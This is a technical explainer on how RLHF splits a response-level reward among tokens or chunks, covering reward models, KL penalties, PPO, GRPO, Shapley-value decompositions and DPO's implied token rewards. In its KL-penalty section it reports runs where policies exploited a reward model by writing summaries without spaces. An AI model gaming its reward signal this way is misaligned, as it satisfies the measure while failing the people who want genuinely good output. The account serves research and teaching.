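# Splitting a Language Model's Reward Among Parts of Its Response

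## How one score for a response trains many tokens

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. A language model writes a response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. RLHF shifts those probabilities so that the responses people prefer become more likely. The judgment usually covers the whole response. A person compares two complete answers, or a program checks a final result, and the outcome is a single number called the response-level reward. But the model chooses each token separately, so training has to use that one number to adjust several hundred choices. The simplest methods apply it equally to all of them.

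### Comparisons, a reward model and a penalty

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the pipeline to short summaries of Reddit posts, in a form that later work largely kept. They started with a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, then collected pairs of summaries of the same post and hired labelers to pick the better one in each pair. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. Each comparison records which summary the labeler preferred, but not which words led to that choice. Even the judgments of whole summaries are noisy, since labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

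The comparisons then train a reward model, which is a copy of the language model with an extra output layer that produces one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{+}) - r(x,y_{-})\big)$$

where $y_{+}$ is the preferred response, $y_{-}$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that a labeler prefers the first response, and a lead of 2 points to about 88%.

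The score has a definite place in the text. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarization pipeline in the open, and their code reads the reward at the end-of-sequence token, the marker with which a response stops. The network also computes a number at every earlier position, so it is tempting to read those off as scores for the individual tokens. They aren't. The loss applies only at the last position, and Huang and colleagues found the earlier numbers almost always negative, whatever the text. (The final score is itself a rough instrument: their largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, matched the human choice in about 69% of held-out comparisons.)

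In the last step the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, because it is a rule for choosing the next token. They also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

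$\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is called a "KL penalty". Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep responses close to those on which the reward model trained. The second purpose matters because a reward model is easy to exploit with text unlike its training data. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a small policy, the divergence climbed to around 50 and 85 despite the penalty, and the policies got high rewards for summaries with no spaces between words. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written references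 less than 20% of the time.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty can be split into one term per token, whereas the reward model gives a single score for the whole response. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many teams training models on reasoning problems now leave the penalty out.

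### Why every token gets the same number

Training aims to raise the expected reward, $J = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, over the responses that the policy writes. The reward model need not be differentiable for this, since the only thing that training changes is how likely each response is. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and so

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

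The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. This is the basic policy gradient. Each term in the sum points in the direction that makes one token more likely, and the same $R$ multiplies every term. If $R$ is positive, the update pushes up every token in the response. (The tokens don't all move equally far. For the raw score behind a token's probability $p$, the gradient is $1-p$, so a token that the policy was going to write anyway hardly moves.)

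A standard way to assign credit more precisely in other areas of reinforcement learning is to ignore any reward that came before an action, because the action cannot have caused it. This doesn't help with a response-level reward, which arrives after the last token. Discounting, which gives an action less credit for rewards that come long after it, doesn't help either. Lambert explains that it would shrink the early tokens' share of the credit for no good reason, and that practically all RLHF code leaves it out.

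Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward $R$ does help. The baseline is some typical reward for the prompt, and the difference $R-b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. Subtracting $b$ leaves the average update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the token in question. This is because the probabilities of all the possible next tokens add up to 1, and the gradient of 1 is zero, so the baseline's contributions cancel.

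Giving every token in a response the same signal does assign credit to individual tokens, but only through averaging over many samples. Suppose the text up to some point and the next token are fixed, and the rest of the response varies. The average multiplier on that token is then the expected reward once the policy has written it, minus the baseline. On average, training therefore pushes a token up relative to its alternatives if it raises the expected reward, and down if it lowers it. A useless token is still rewarded when it appears in a good response, but if the choice of token makes no difference to the expected reward, these pushes cancel over many samples.

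Training every token on the score of the whole response makes the signal for each part noisy. Suppose a policy includes a certain false sentence in half its responses, and that responses earn a reward of 1 or 0. Those with the sentence earn a 1 40% of the time, and those without it 60% of the time. Subtracting the baseline of 0.5 gives each response with the sentence a multiplier of either +0.5 or −0.5, and these multipliers average −0.1. Four times out of ten, the multiplier is positive and the update makes the false sentence more likely. It takes about 24 responses with the sentence before the standard error of the average shrinks to the size of the effect, even though the effect in this example is large and only one sentence varies.

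Longer responses make this problem worse. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) estimates that the variance of the total update grows in proportion to the number of actions that share the reward. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Zhang puts a typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens and a solution to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more, still with one reward at the end.

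### Spreading the reward with a value function, or not at all

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues used, reduces the noise with a second network, the value function. The value function takes an unfinished response and predicts the reward it will get once finished. In their summarization work, this network was as large as the policy and started as a copy of the reward model.

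Lambert illustrates the idea with a response whose final reward is 0.73. Before successive tokens, the value function predicts 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. The simplest advantage for a token is the final reward minus the prediction made just before it, which gives 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. Early tokens get more because the outcome was still in doubt when the policy chose them. Another option uses the change from each prediction to the next, which gives 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0. These changes add up to 0.28, the gap between the first prediction and the final reward, so they already divide the reward among tokens. PPO normally blends the two versions, using a setting $\lambda$ that runs from 0 (only the change between predictions) to 1 (only the final reward minus the prediction). Huang and colleagues used 0.95.

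With $\lambda = 1$, the prediction is only a baseline, so a poor value function makes the update noisy but still right on average. With smaller $\lambda$, the predictions become part of the credit itself, so their errors bias the update. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) describe this as accepting bias to reduce variance, and they doubt that it is worthwhile for a language model that starts from extensive pretraining.

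Accurate value predictions are also hard to learn. In one summary that Huang and colleagues logged, the last token receives the reward model's score of 4.50, and the other tokens receive only KL penalties. A value function has to learn from such records to estimate the value of each unfinished response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, cites this difficulty as a reason to drop the value function, along with the memory and computation that a second large network requires.

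Its replacement is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs), each response $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and every token in that response receives the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation puts rewards from different prompts on a common scale, but it also enlarges the advantages when a prompt's responses barely differ in reward. Standard GRPO also divides each response's contribution by the response's length. In Lambert's example, each token gets a weight of 0.25 in a four-token response and 0.14 in a seven-token response. However, GRPO does not distinguish between tokens in the same response that determined the reward and those that had no effect on it.

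### One action or many

These algorithms are based on two descriptions of what the policy does. In the first, the whole response is a single action. The prompt is the situation, and the policy picks one response and receives one reward. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine. In the second, each token is an action, and the situation is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward is then zero at every step except the last, ignoring the KL penalty.

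The basic policy gradient is the same whether the whole response or each token is treated as an action, because the log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The two views differ when an algorithm gives different tokens different advantages. Lambert compares them in a short code example, in which two responses with rewards of 3 and 1 have a baseline of 2. Under the one-action view, every token of the first response gets an advantage of +1 and every token of the second gets −1. Under the token view, with a value function, the advantages in the first response might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5.

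Ahmadian and colleagues argue for the one-action view, and their experiments favoured it. They reason that only complete responses are rewarded, so there is no true intermediate reward for a value function to recover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* adds that each new state in text generation is just the old text plus the new token, so the policy has nothing to learn about how its environment responds. Both are fair points about how to optimise a response-level reward, but the one-action view cannot express that the second sentence of a response was good and the third was bad.

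### Four responses and one false sentence

For example, suppose a policy writes four responses to the prompt "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon, and who was on board?" A grader gives 1 to the two responses that are good overall and 0 to the other two. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each good response an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 and each of the others an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

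| Response | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| A: right date, right crew, and the sentence "The rocket lifted off from Texas" | 1 | +1 |
| B: wrong date, right crew | 0 | −1 |
| C: right date, two of the three astronauts missing | 0 | −1 |
| D: right date, right crew | 1 | +1 |

The rocket lifted off from Florida, so the Texas sentence is wrong. But its tokens get +1, the same as the tokens of the correct date, and the update makes the sentence more likely. The reverse happens in Response B, where the correct list of astronauts gets −1 along with the wrong date.

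The size of a response's advantage depends on the scores of the other responses in its group. If D had also scored 0, the rewards would have been 1, 0, 0, 0, and every token of A, including those in the false sentence, would have received an advantage of about +1.73. If all four responses had scored 1, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have provided no training signal. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on supervising the separate steps of a solution, also points out this limitation.

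Averaging would eventually correct the Texas sentence if the sentence lowers a response's score often enough for the effect to be distinguishable from noise. If the grader tends to overlook the sentence, averaging may never correct it.

A reader correcting the response would strike out only the sentence about Texas. Training can do something similar by dividing the response into chunks and giving each chunk its own credit, which is a share of the response-level reward. A chunk is any unbroken run of tokens, from a single token to several sentences. The Texas sentence would get a negative credit, and the correct date would keep its positive one. But suppose the next sentence had been "No, that is wrong: mission control was in Texas, and the launch was in Florida." The false sentence would then do much less harm, and some of its effect on the score would also depend on the correction. In that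 case, it is unclear whether the false sentence alone should get the blame.

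## When a reward can be split exactly among chunks

Giving the Texas sentence its own share of the reward can involve one or more of three separate requirements. In a complete decomposition, the credits add up to the response-level reward. If the reward is additive, each chunk's credit is the same whatever text surrounds it, and the reward is the sum of these separate chunk scores. In a targeted decomposition, a few named chunks receive all the credit and every other token receives zero.

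Some rewards meet all three demands. Suppose a grader starts every response at 1 and deducts 0.1 for each misspelled word. The deductions account for the whole difference between 1 and the final score, each misspelling lowers the score by 0.1 wherever it occurs, and correctly spelled words get nothing. Judgments of whether an answer is helpful or funny rarely work like this. They can still be split into credits that add up to the total, and it is easy to then treat those credits as if they had the other two properties.

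### Credits that add up

A complete decomposition exists for every response and every reward. Call the text up to a given token a prefix, score every prefix, and give each token the change in score that it brings. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use this rule:

$$c_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

When the credits are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, and only the two ends remain:

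$$\sum_{t} c_t = R(x,y) - R(x,\text{no response})$$

The last term is the score of the prompt alone. It is the same for every response to that prompt, so it does not affect which response scores higher.

In an example from Li and colleagues, the prompt asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and a response that begins "Yes" gets a reward of 0.8. Ordinary training places the whole 0.8 on the end-of-sequence token, whereas Li and colleagues want "Yes" to get the largest share because it answers the question. But the ordinary placement is also a complete decomposition, and even a targeted one with the end-of-sequence token as the named chunk, though this doesn't mean that the token earned the reward. Targeting is only informative if the text that gets no credit makes no difference to the score.

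A correct sum is also no evidence that the intermediate scores mean anything, because any intermediate scores give the same sum. Suppose a response has three chunks, the prompt alone scores 0.1 and the finished response scores 0.9. If the prefixes in between score 0.5 and 0.2, the credits are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 0.8. If those prefixes instead score −40 and 1,000, the credits are −40.1, 1,040 and −999.1, which still add up to 0.8.

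This matters for RED, which takes its intermediate scores from the reward model's output at each position. Li and colleagues describe those outputs as cumulative evaluations of the text so far, but the usual training loss applies only to the last one. Giving the reward model each prefix as a finished response would produce different credits with the same total.

Some complete decompositions don't use prefixes, such as dividing the reward equally among the tokens. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly each sentence influences the reward, convert the estimates into positive shares that add up to 1, and multiply each share by the total reward. The sentence credits add up exactly to the total, but they all have the same sign as it, so a false sentence in a response with a positive reward would get a positive credit, though perhaps a small one.

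Each of these credits can depend on context. Li and colleagues acknowledge that each of their token rewards depends on both the previous prefix and the current one. Each token's term in the KL penalty also depends on how probable the token was at that point in the text.

### A test for additivity

Additivity is a real restriction on the reward, and with two chunks it takes four scores to check. Let $R(AB)$ be the reward with both chunks present, $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ the rewards with only one of them, and $R(\text{neither})$ the reward with both absent. The reward is additive in the two chunks if

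$$R(AB) - R(A) - R(B) + R(\text{neither}) = 0$$

Moving two terms to the other side gives $R(AB) - R(B) = R(A) - R(\text{neither})$, so adding A changes the reward by the same amount whether or not B is there. This matches the general definition in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024), where a function of many variables is additive in one variable if it is the sum of a part that depends only on that variable and a part that does not depend on it.

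If the left side of the test is not zero, it equals the interaction, the part of the reward that the two chunks produce jointly. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) use the same quantity in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* to study which inputs a neural network combines. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains, its sign distinguishes two kinds of interaction. A positive sign means the chunks are complementary, worth more together than their separate contributions suggest, while a negative sign means they are worth less together, as when one chunk repeats the other.

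With more than two chunks, the test has to give zero for every pair, whichever other chunks are present. An additive reward over 20 sentences is determined by just 21 numbers, one for each sentence and one for the empty response, whereas an arbitrary reward can have a different value for each of the 1,048,576 subsets of those sentences.

Pass/fail rewards almost never satisfy the condition. In the Apollo 11 example, a response with the right date and the right crew scored 1, and a wrong date or an incomplete crew reduced the score to 0. If we count a faulty chunk as absent and suppose that a response with both faults also scores 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the entire reward. In general, a reward that is always 0 or 1 can be additive only if at most one chunk matters. If two chunks each changed the score by a fixed amount, each amount would have to be 1 or −1, and some combination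 of including or omitting them would give a score other than 0 or 1.

The result also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a reward model gives 0 with neither chunk, 2 with either one and 4 with both. These scores are additive. The logistic function turns them into probabilities of beating a response that scores 0, namely 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the test on those gives −0.28. So the same two sentences contribute independently to the score but look partly redundant if the reward is a win rate. (Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by one, does no such damage. If the interaction was zero before, it stays zero.)

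### What "absent" means in a text

$R(A)$ is the reward for the response without B, and B can be removed in more than one way. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that a machine learning model has no built-in rule for scoring a subset of its inputs, so anyone who wants such scores must first define presence and absence. For text, Dhamdhere and colleagues substitute a placeholder, such as a word outside the model's vocabulary. In *SCAR* (2025), Cao, Zhang and colleagues fill the gap with empty spaces. Chen and colleagues swap in alternative versions of the sentence.

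A sentence's credit can depend heavily on whether we delete or replace it, and on what we replace it with. Suppose the response "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. It carried Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins" scores 1. Deleting the first sentence might lower the score to 0.3, replacing it with "Apollo 11 was a NASA mission" might lower it to 0.5, and giving a wrong date might lower it to 0.1. The first sentence's credit would then be 0.7, 0.5 or 0.9. The 0.7 includes the harm from leaving "It" with nothing to refer to, and the 0.9 includes the harm from stating something false.

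*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that credits are highly sensitive to the value that replaces a missing feature, and that tabular data rarely has a neutral value to use. Finding a neutral replacement is probably no easier for text, because a response full of blanks is unlike anything in a reward model's training data, and reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text.

Cao and colleagues describe a more natural option but do not implement it. It keeps the chosen chunks, has the policy rewrite the rest many times, and averages the rewards. This avoids strange half-empty responses but changes what the credit measures. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, illustrate the problem with a function that depends only on a variable $y$. In their data, another variable $x$ reliably indicates the value of $y$ for the case in question. Averaging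 over the data that match the known variables gives $x$ half the credit, although the function never uses it.

The same could happen in a response whose reward depends only on whether the date is right. Suppose the policy nearly always gets the date right after the opening "Let me check the date carefully." Deleting the opening from a finished response would not change the reward. But if the policy rewrites everything after the opening, the average reward is high, so the opening gets credit. Both results are valid, but deletion measures only what the opening adds to this particular text, while rewriting also measures its effect on the text that follows, which is often what matters to someone training the policy.

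### Three pairs of chunks

We can see how the sharing rule affects the credits by fixing the scores in three cases, each with $R(\text{neither}) = 0$. In the additive case, A alone earns 0.6, B alone earns 0.4 and together they earn 1, so the interaction is 0. In the complementary case, each earns 0 alone and they earn 1 together, so the interaction is 1. In the redundant case, each earns 1 alone and they still earn only 1 together, so the interaction is −1.

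Three rules are common. Prefix differences credit A with the score it gets on its own and B with whatever it adds after A. Leave-one-out credits each chunk with the drop in reward from removing it from the full response. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a chunk's contribution over the orders in which the chunks could be added. With two chunks, A's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first, $R(A) - R(\text{neither})$, and what it adds when B is already there, $R(AB) - R(B)$.

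| Case | Prefix differences (A, B) | Sum | Leaving one out (A, B) | Sum | Shapley value (A, B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 |
| Complementary | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Redundant | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

When the reward is additive, all the rules give the same credits. Otherwise, they differ only in how they assign the interaction. Prefix differences add all of it to the later chunk's credit. Leaving one chunk out adds all of it to both chunks' credits, so the sum of the credits is too large by 1 in the complementary case and too small by 1 in the redundant case. The Shapley value adds half of it to each chunk's credit.

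The double counting grows with the number of chunks. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a group that earns 1 if everyone takes part and nothing if anyone is missing. Removing any one member reduces the group's earnings by 1, so the group cannot pay every member that amount. Similarly, if a ten-step proof earns 1 when every step is correct and nothing otherwise, leaving out one step at a time gives each step a credit of 1, for a total of 10.

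The Shapley value solves this, but it gives each chunk half the reward in both the complementary and redundant cases. Deleting only A removes the entire reward in the complementary case and none of it in the redundant case, so the credits alone don't show whether deleting a chunk is safe.

### The Shapley value

For $n$ chunks forming a set $N$, the Shapley value of chunk $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[R(S \cup \{i\}) - R(S)\big]$$

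Here $S$ is any selection of the other chunks, and the bracket is the change in reward when $i$ joins that selection. The chunks can be added in $n!$ orders, and the fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the chunks in $S$ come before $i$. Whatever the order, each included chunk keeps its original place in the text.

Within any single order, the changes telescope from the empty response to the full one, just as prefix differences do. Their sum is the same in every order, so the averages have that sum too:

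$$\sum_i \phi_i = R(N) - R(\varnothing)$$

This property is called efficiency. The Shapley value is the only way to assign credit that has both efficiency and three other properties. Two chunks get equal credit if they always contribute the same amount as each other. A chunk that never changes the reward gets zero credit. When two rewards are added together, each chunk's credit is the sum of its credits for the separate rewards.

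Gevaert and Saeys give scores for three players, which we can treat as three chunks. Alone, A scores 1, B scores 2 and C scores 4. A and B together score 3, A and C score 5, B and C score 7, and all three score 8. Averaging each chunk's contribution over the six possible orders gives Shapley values of 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8. Prefix differences give 1, 2 and 5, which also add up to 8, while leaving one out gives 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9. A gets 1 under all three rules because it adds 1 whichever other chunks are present. The rules disagree about B and C because those two have an interaction of 1, meaning they score 1 more together than the sum of their separate scores. So a chunk can have an unambiguous credit even when the reward isn't additive.

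The rule is unique, but the credits it assigns still depend on how one removes chunks, because the formula needs a score for every subset. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several versions of the rule from the literature and conclude that their results differ enough to make the uniqueness theorem meaningless in practice. Gevaert and Saeys describe any credit computed by removing parts as the result of three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove a part, and how to summarise the results. The four properties constrain only the third choice.

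The value assigned to the empty response affects every chunk's credit. Cao and colleagues set it to zero so that the Shapley values add up to the full reward. If the reward model gives an empty response a score of $b$, this convention adds $b/n$ to the credit of each of the $n$ chunks. With $b = -2$ and ten sentences, each sentence loses 0.2 regardless of its content.

One way out is to stop forcing the interaction onto single chunks. The index that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose can give separate credits to pairs, and for two chunks it amounts to

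$$R(AB) = R(\text{neither}) + a + b + I$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the chunks' contributions on their own and $I$ is the interaction. This is an exact account of the reward. However, a policy gradient update needs a number for each token, and no token corresponds to $I$, so training has to attach it to one chunk or divide it between them. Sundararajan and Najmi describe single-feature credits as "a kind of forced linearization of the function", and the description fits chunk credits as well.

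### The token rewards implied by DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a training method that appears to get credits for tokens without any of these choices. It adjusts the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. Its starting point is a formula for the policy that maximises a reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

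$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $p_t$ be the probability that this policy gives to the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the text so far, and let $q_t$ be the probability under the starting model. Taking logarithms, solving for the reward and writing the probability of the response as a product over its tokens gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

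Each term of the sum is an implied reward for one token. It is positive if the trained policy makes the token more likely than the starting model did, and negative if it makes the token less likely. The terms add up to the response's reward except for $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so this constant cancels.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the terms are also prefix differences. When the reward arrives at the end, each token's implied reward is the change in the text's value when that token is added. The value of a prefix is the highest expected value of the final reward minus the remaining KL penalty, and the value of a finished response is its reward.

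These credits depend heavily on the starting model, even when the response and its reward stay the same. For example, set $\beta = 1$ and let the reward be 1 if a response contains both the set-up and the punchline of a joke, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the starting model writes the set-up half the time and, independently, the punchline half the time. The value is then 0.36 before the joke, 0.62 after the set-up and 1 at the end, so the set-up gets a credit of 0.26 and the punchline gets 0.38. If the starting model still writes the set-up half the time but always follows it with the punchline, the values are 0.62, 1 and 1, so the set-up gets 0.38 and the punchline gets 0.

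Comparisons of whole responses also cannot determine which token rewards are right. Suppose we assign a number $\Phi$ to every prefix, with $\Phi$ equal to zero for finished responses, and add the change in $\Phi$ at each token to that token's reward. The additions telescope to a constant that depends only on the prompt, so every comparison comes out as before. The best policy also stays the same, though training may take a different path to it. Rafailov and colleagues treat token rewards that differ in this way as equivalent, and they prove that DPO can represent one member of every such family. Since the preference data determine only the family, the specific member follows from the form of the DPO reward.

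Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which the implied credits look sensible. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries and examined a summary of a post about a job offer. They then changed the offer in the summary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implied token rewards changed at the altered words and hardly changed elsewhere. They call this an early qualitative sign and ask for larger studies. The example is also a favourable case for splitting, since each altered detail contradicts the post whether or not the other is there.

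Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, are less satisfied with the implied rewards because the training data gives no token-level guidance for them. They get a second set of token rewards by asking a language model to rewrite the response, once to improve it and once to make it worse, and comparing each token's probability under the two instructions. They note that these rewards need not add up to the reward in the preference data, so they keep the ordinary DPO loss for the whole response and use the second set only in an extra training term. This gives up completeness in exchange for more direct evidence about each token.

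### How sentences interact

Ordinary text has many positive and negative interactions between its parts. The set-up and punchline of a joke complement each other, as do the premises of an argument that fails if any one is missing. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a smaller example from sentiment analysis, in which "not" reverses the effect of "good" and neither word has a fixed contribution. Chen and colleagues argue that token contributions depend so heavily on context that deriving token rewards directly from one score is "ill-posed". They consider sentences a better unit but add that sentences also play complementary roles.

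Repetition is an example of the redundant case. If a response gives the correct dose of a medicine twice, deleting either sentence leaves the dose in the response, so leaving out one sentence at a time gives neither any credit. Prefix differences credit the first mention and give the second no credit, or negative credit if the grader penalizes repetition. For repetition, this seems the most reasonable of the three answers.

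A claim followed by a qualification is harder, because different rules can give the same chunk credit of opposite signs. In the response "This medicine is safe, but not if you have liver disease," suppose the claim alone scores −0.5 because it is dangerous, the qualification alone scores 0, and the two together score 1, so the interaction is 1.5. Prefix differences give the claim −0.5 and the qualification 1.5, Shapley values give them 0.25 and 0.75, and leaving one out gives them 1 and 1.5. If training used these credits directly as multipliers, the claim would become less likely under prefix differences and more likely under the other two rules. The Texas sentence and its correction raise the same difficulty, except that the best response there would contain neither.

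Two sentences that contradict each other may each be fine alone. For example, a recommendation to accept a job and a recommendation to turn it down might each score 0.7, while a response that makes both might score 0. Prefix differences give 0.7 to the first recommendation and −0.7 to the second, leaving one out gives −0.7 to each, and the Shapley value gives 0 to each. The fault is in the combination, and deleting either sentence would fix it.

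When a response is penalized for an omission, no chunk contains the error. One of the Apollo 11 responses scored 0 because it left out two of the three astronauts, although everything it said was correct. A complete decomposition has to account for the low score using only the tokens that are present. Equal shares would spread the loss over correct text. Prefix differences could assign the loss to the end-of-sequence token if the earlier prefix scores reflected an expectation that the missing names would still appear. This makes some sense, because the policy's mistake was to stop. But a targeted decomposition that can assign fault only to sentences in the response has no suitable sentence to choose.

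In other cases, using larger chunks makes an exact split possible. In the three-chunk example from Gevaert and Saeys, A contributed 1 and only B and C interacted. Merging B and C into one chunk makes the reward exactly additive, with 1 for A and 7 for the merged chunk. Similarly, a joke can be one chunk, and so can a claim with its qualification. However, every token in a merged chunk gets its signal from the same score, and if everything in a response interacts, the only chunk left is the whole response.

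## How training on split rewards changes what is learned

Two training methods can use the same complete decomposition and still change the policy in opposite directions. For example, one may multiply a chunk's update by that chunk's credit alone, while the other multiplies it by the sum of that credit and the credits of all later chunks.

### The gradient as a double sum

Suppose a response has chunks $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and its reward is the sum of chunk rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, where $r_j$ depends only on the prompt and the text up to the end of chunk $j$. Prefix differences give such a sum for any reward, up to a constant, so this doesn't assume that the reward is additive. Let

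$$g_i = \nabla \log \pi(c_i \mid x, c_{<i})$$

be the direction that makes chunk $i$ more likely, given the prompt and the earlier chunks. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, write the policy gradient as the expected product of two sums, one over the policy's choices and one over the rewards. Multiplying out the product gives a term for every pair of chunks:

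$$\nabla J = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbb{E}\big[g_i\, r_j\big]$$

In each term, $i$ is the chunk whose probability the update changes, and $j$ is the chunk that earned the reward.

If $j$ comes before $i$, the term is zero on average. The text before chunk $i$ already fixes $r_j$, and given that text, $g_i$ averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline cancels. Dropping these terms reduces noise without biasing the update. The terms with $i=j$ measure a chunk's effect on its own reward, and the terms where $j$ comes after $i$ measure its effect on a later chunk's reward.

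The cancellation fails if $r_j$ depends on text after chunk $j$, as Shapley values and leave-one-out credits do. In the earlier example of a claim that a medicine is safe, the claim's Shapley value is −0.5 if the response stops there and 0.25 if the warning about liver disease follows. The warning therefore raises the claim's credit by 0.75, and this increase appears in a term where $j$ comes before $i$. An algorithm that dropped the term would give the warning only half the credit it should get.

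### Training each chunk on its own reward

The simplest way to use chunk rewards is to multiply each chunk's update by its own reward. This keeps the terms with $i=j$ and drops those that pair a chunk with a later chunk's reward. The dropped terms are all zero if earlier text doesn't affect the expected later reward. Earlier text can affect it by changing the reward a given later chunk gets, as a set-up does for a punchline, or by changing which later chunk the policy writes. An additive reward rules out only the first effect.

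With the grader that deducts points for misspellings, for example, the policy might tend to misspell words after opening in the style of a text message. The opening then lowers the expected reward, but it may contain no misspellings and so lose no points itself. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning tasks in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning and then an answer. In the simplest case, the grader checks only the answer, so the reasoning affects the reward only by changing which answer the policy is likely to give. If each chunk got only its own reward, the reasoning would get nothing.

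Own-reward training can even move a policy toward worse responses. Suppose a policy chooses between two openings and then always delivers the same punchline. Opening X is a mildly amusing remark that spoils the punchline, and opening Y is the set-up.

| Opening | Reward for the opening | Reward for the punchline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If $p$ is the probability of Y, the expected total reward is $p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.8p$, which has a slope of +0.8 in $p$. The opening's own expected reward is $0.2(1-p)$, which has a slope of −0.2. Own-reward training therefore drives the policy towards X, where it gets a total reward of 0.2 although 1 was available. This happens even though every number in the table is correct and the credits add up to the total in both rows, because the punchline's reward of 1 reinforces only the punchline, which the policy was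 going to write anyway. The missing term, with the opening as $i$ and the punchline as $j$, has a slope of +1, and adding it to −0.2 gives the correct 0.8.

One fix is to credit each opening with the change it makes to the expected total. At $p = 0.5$, the expected total is 0.6 before the policy chooses. Choosing Y raises it to 1 and choosing X lowers it to 0.2, so the credits are +0.4 and −0.4. They differ by 0.8, which restores the slope. The punchline gets a credit of zero because the opening already determines it.

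These credits depend on the policy. At $p = 0.9$ the expected total is 0.92, so Y gets +0.08 and X gets −0.72. Both credits have fallen by 0.32. The old credits would still push the policy in the right direction in this example, although they would no longer average to zero. But old credits can be badly wrong if the policy is also learning what to write after the opening.

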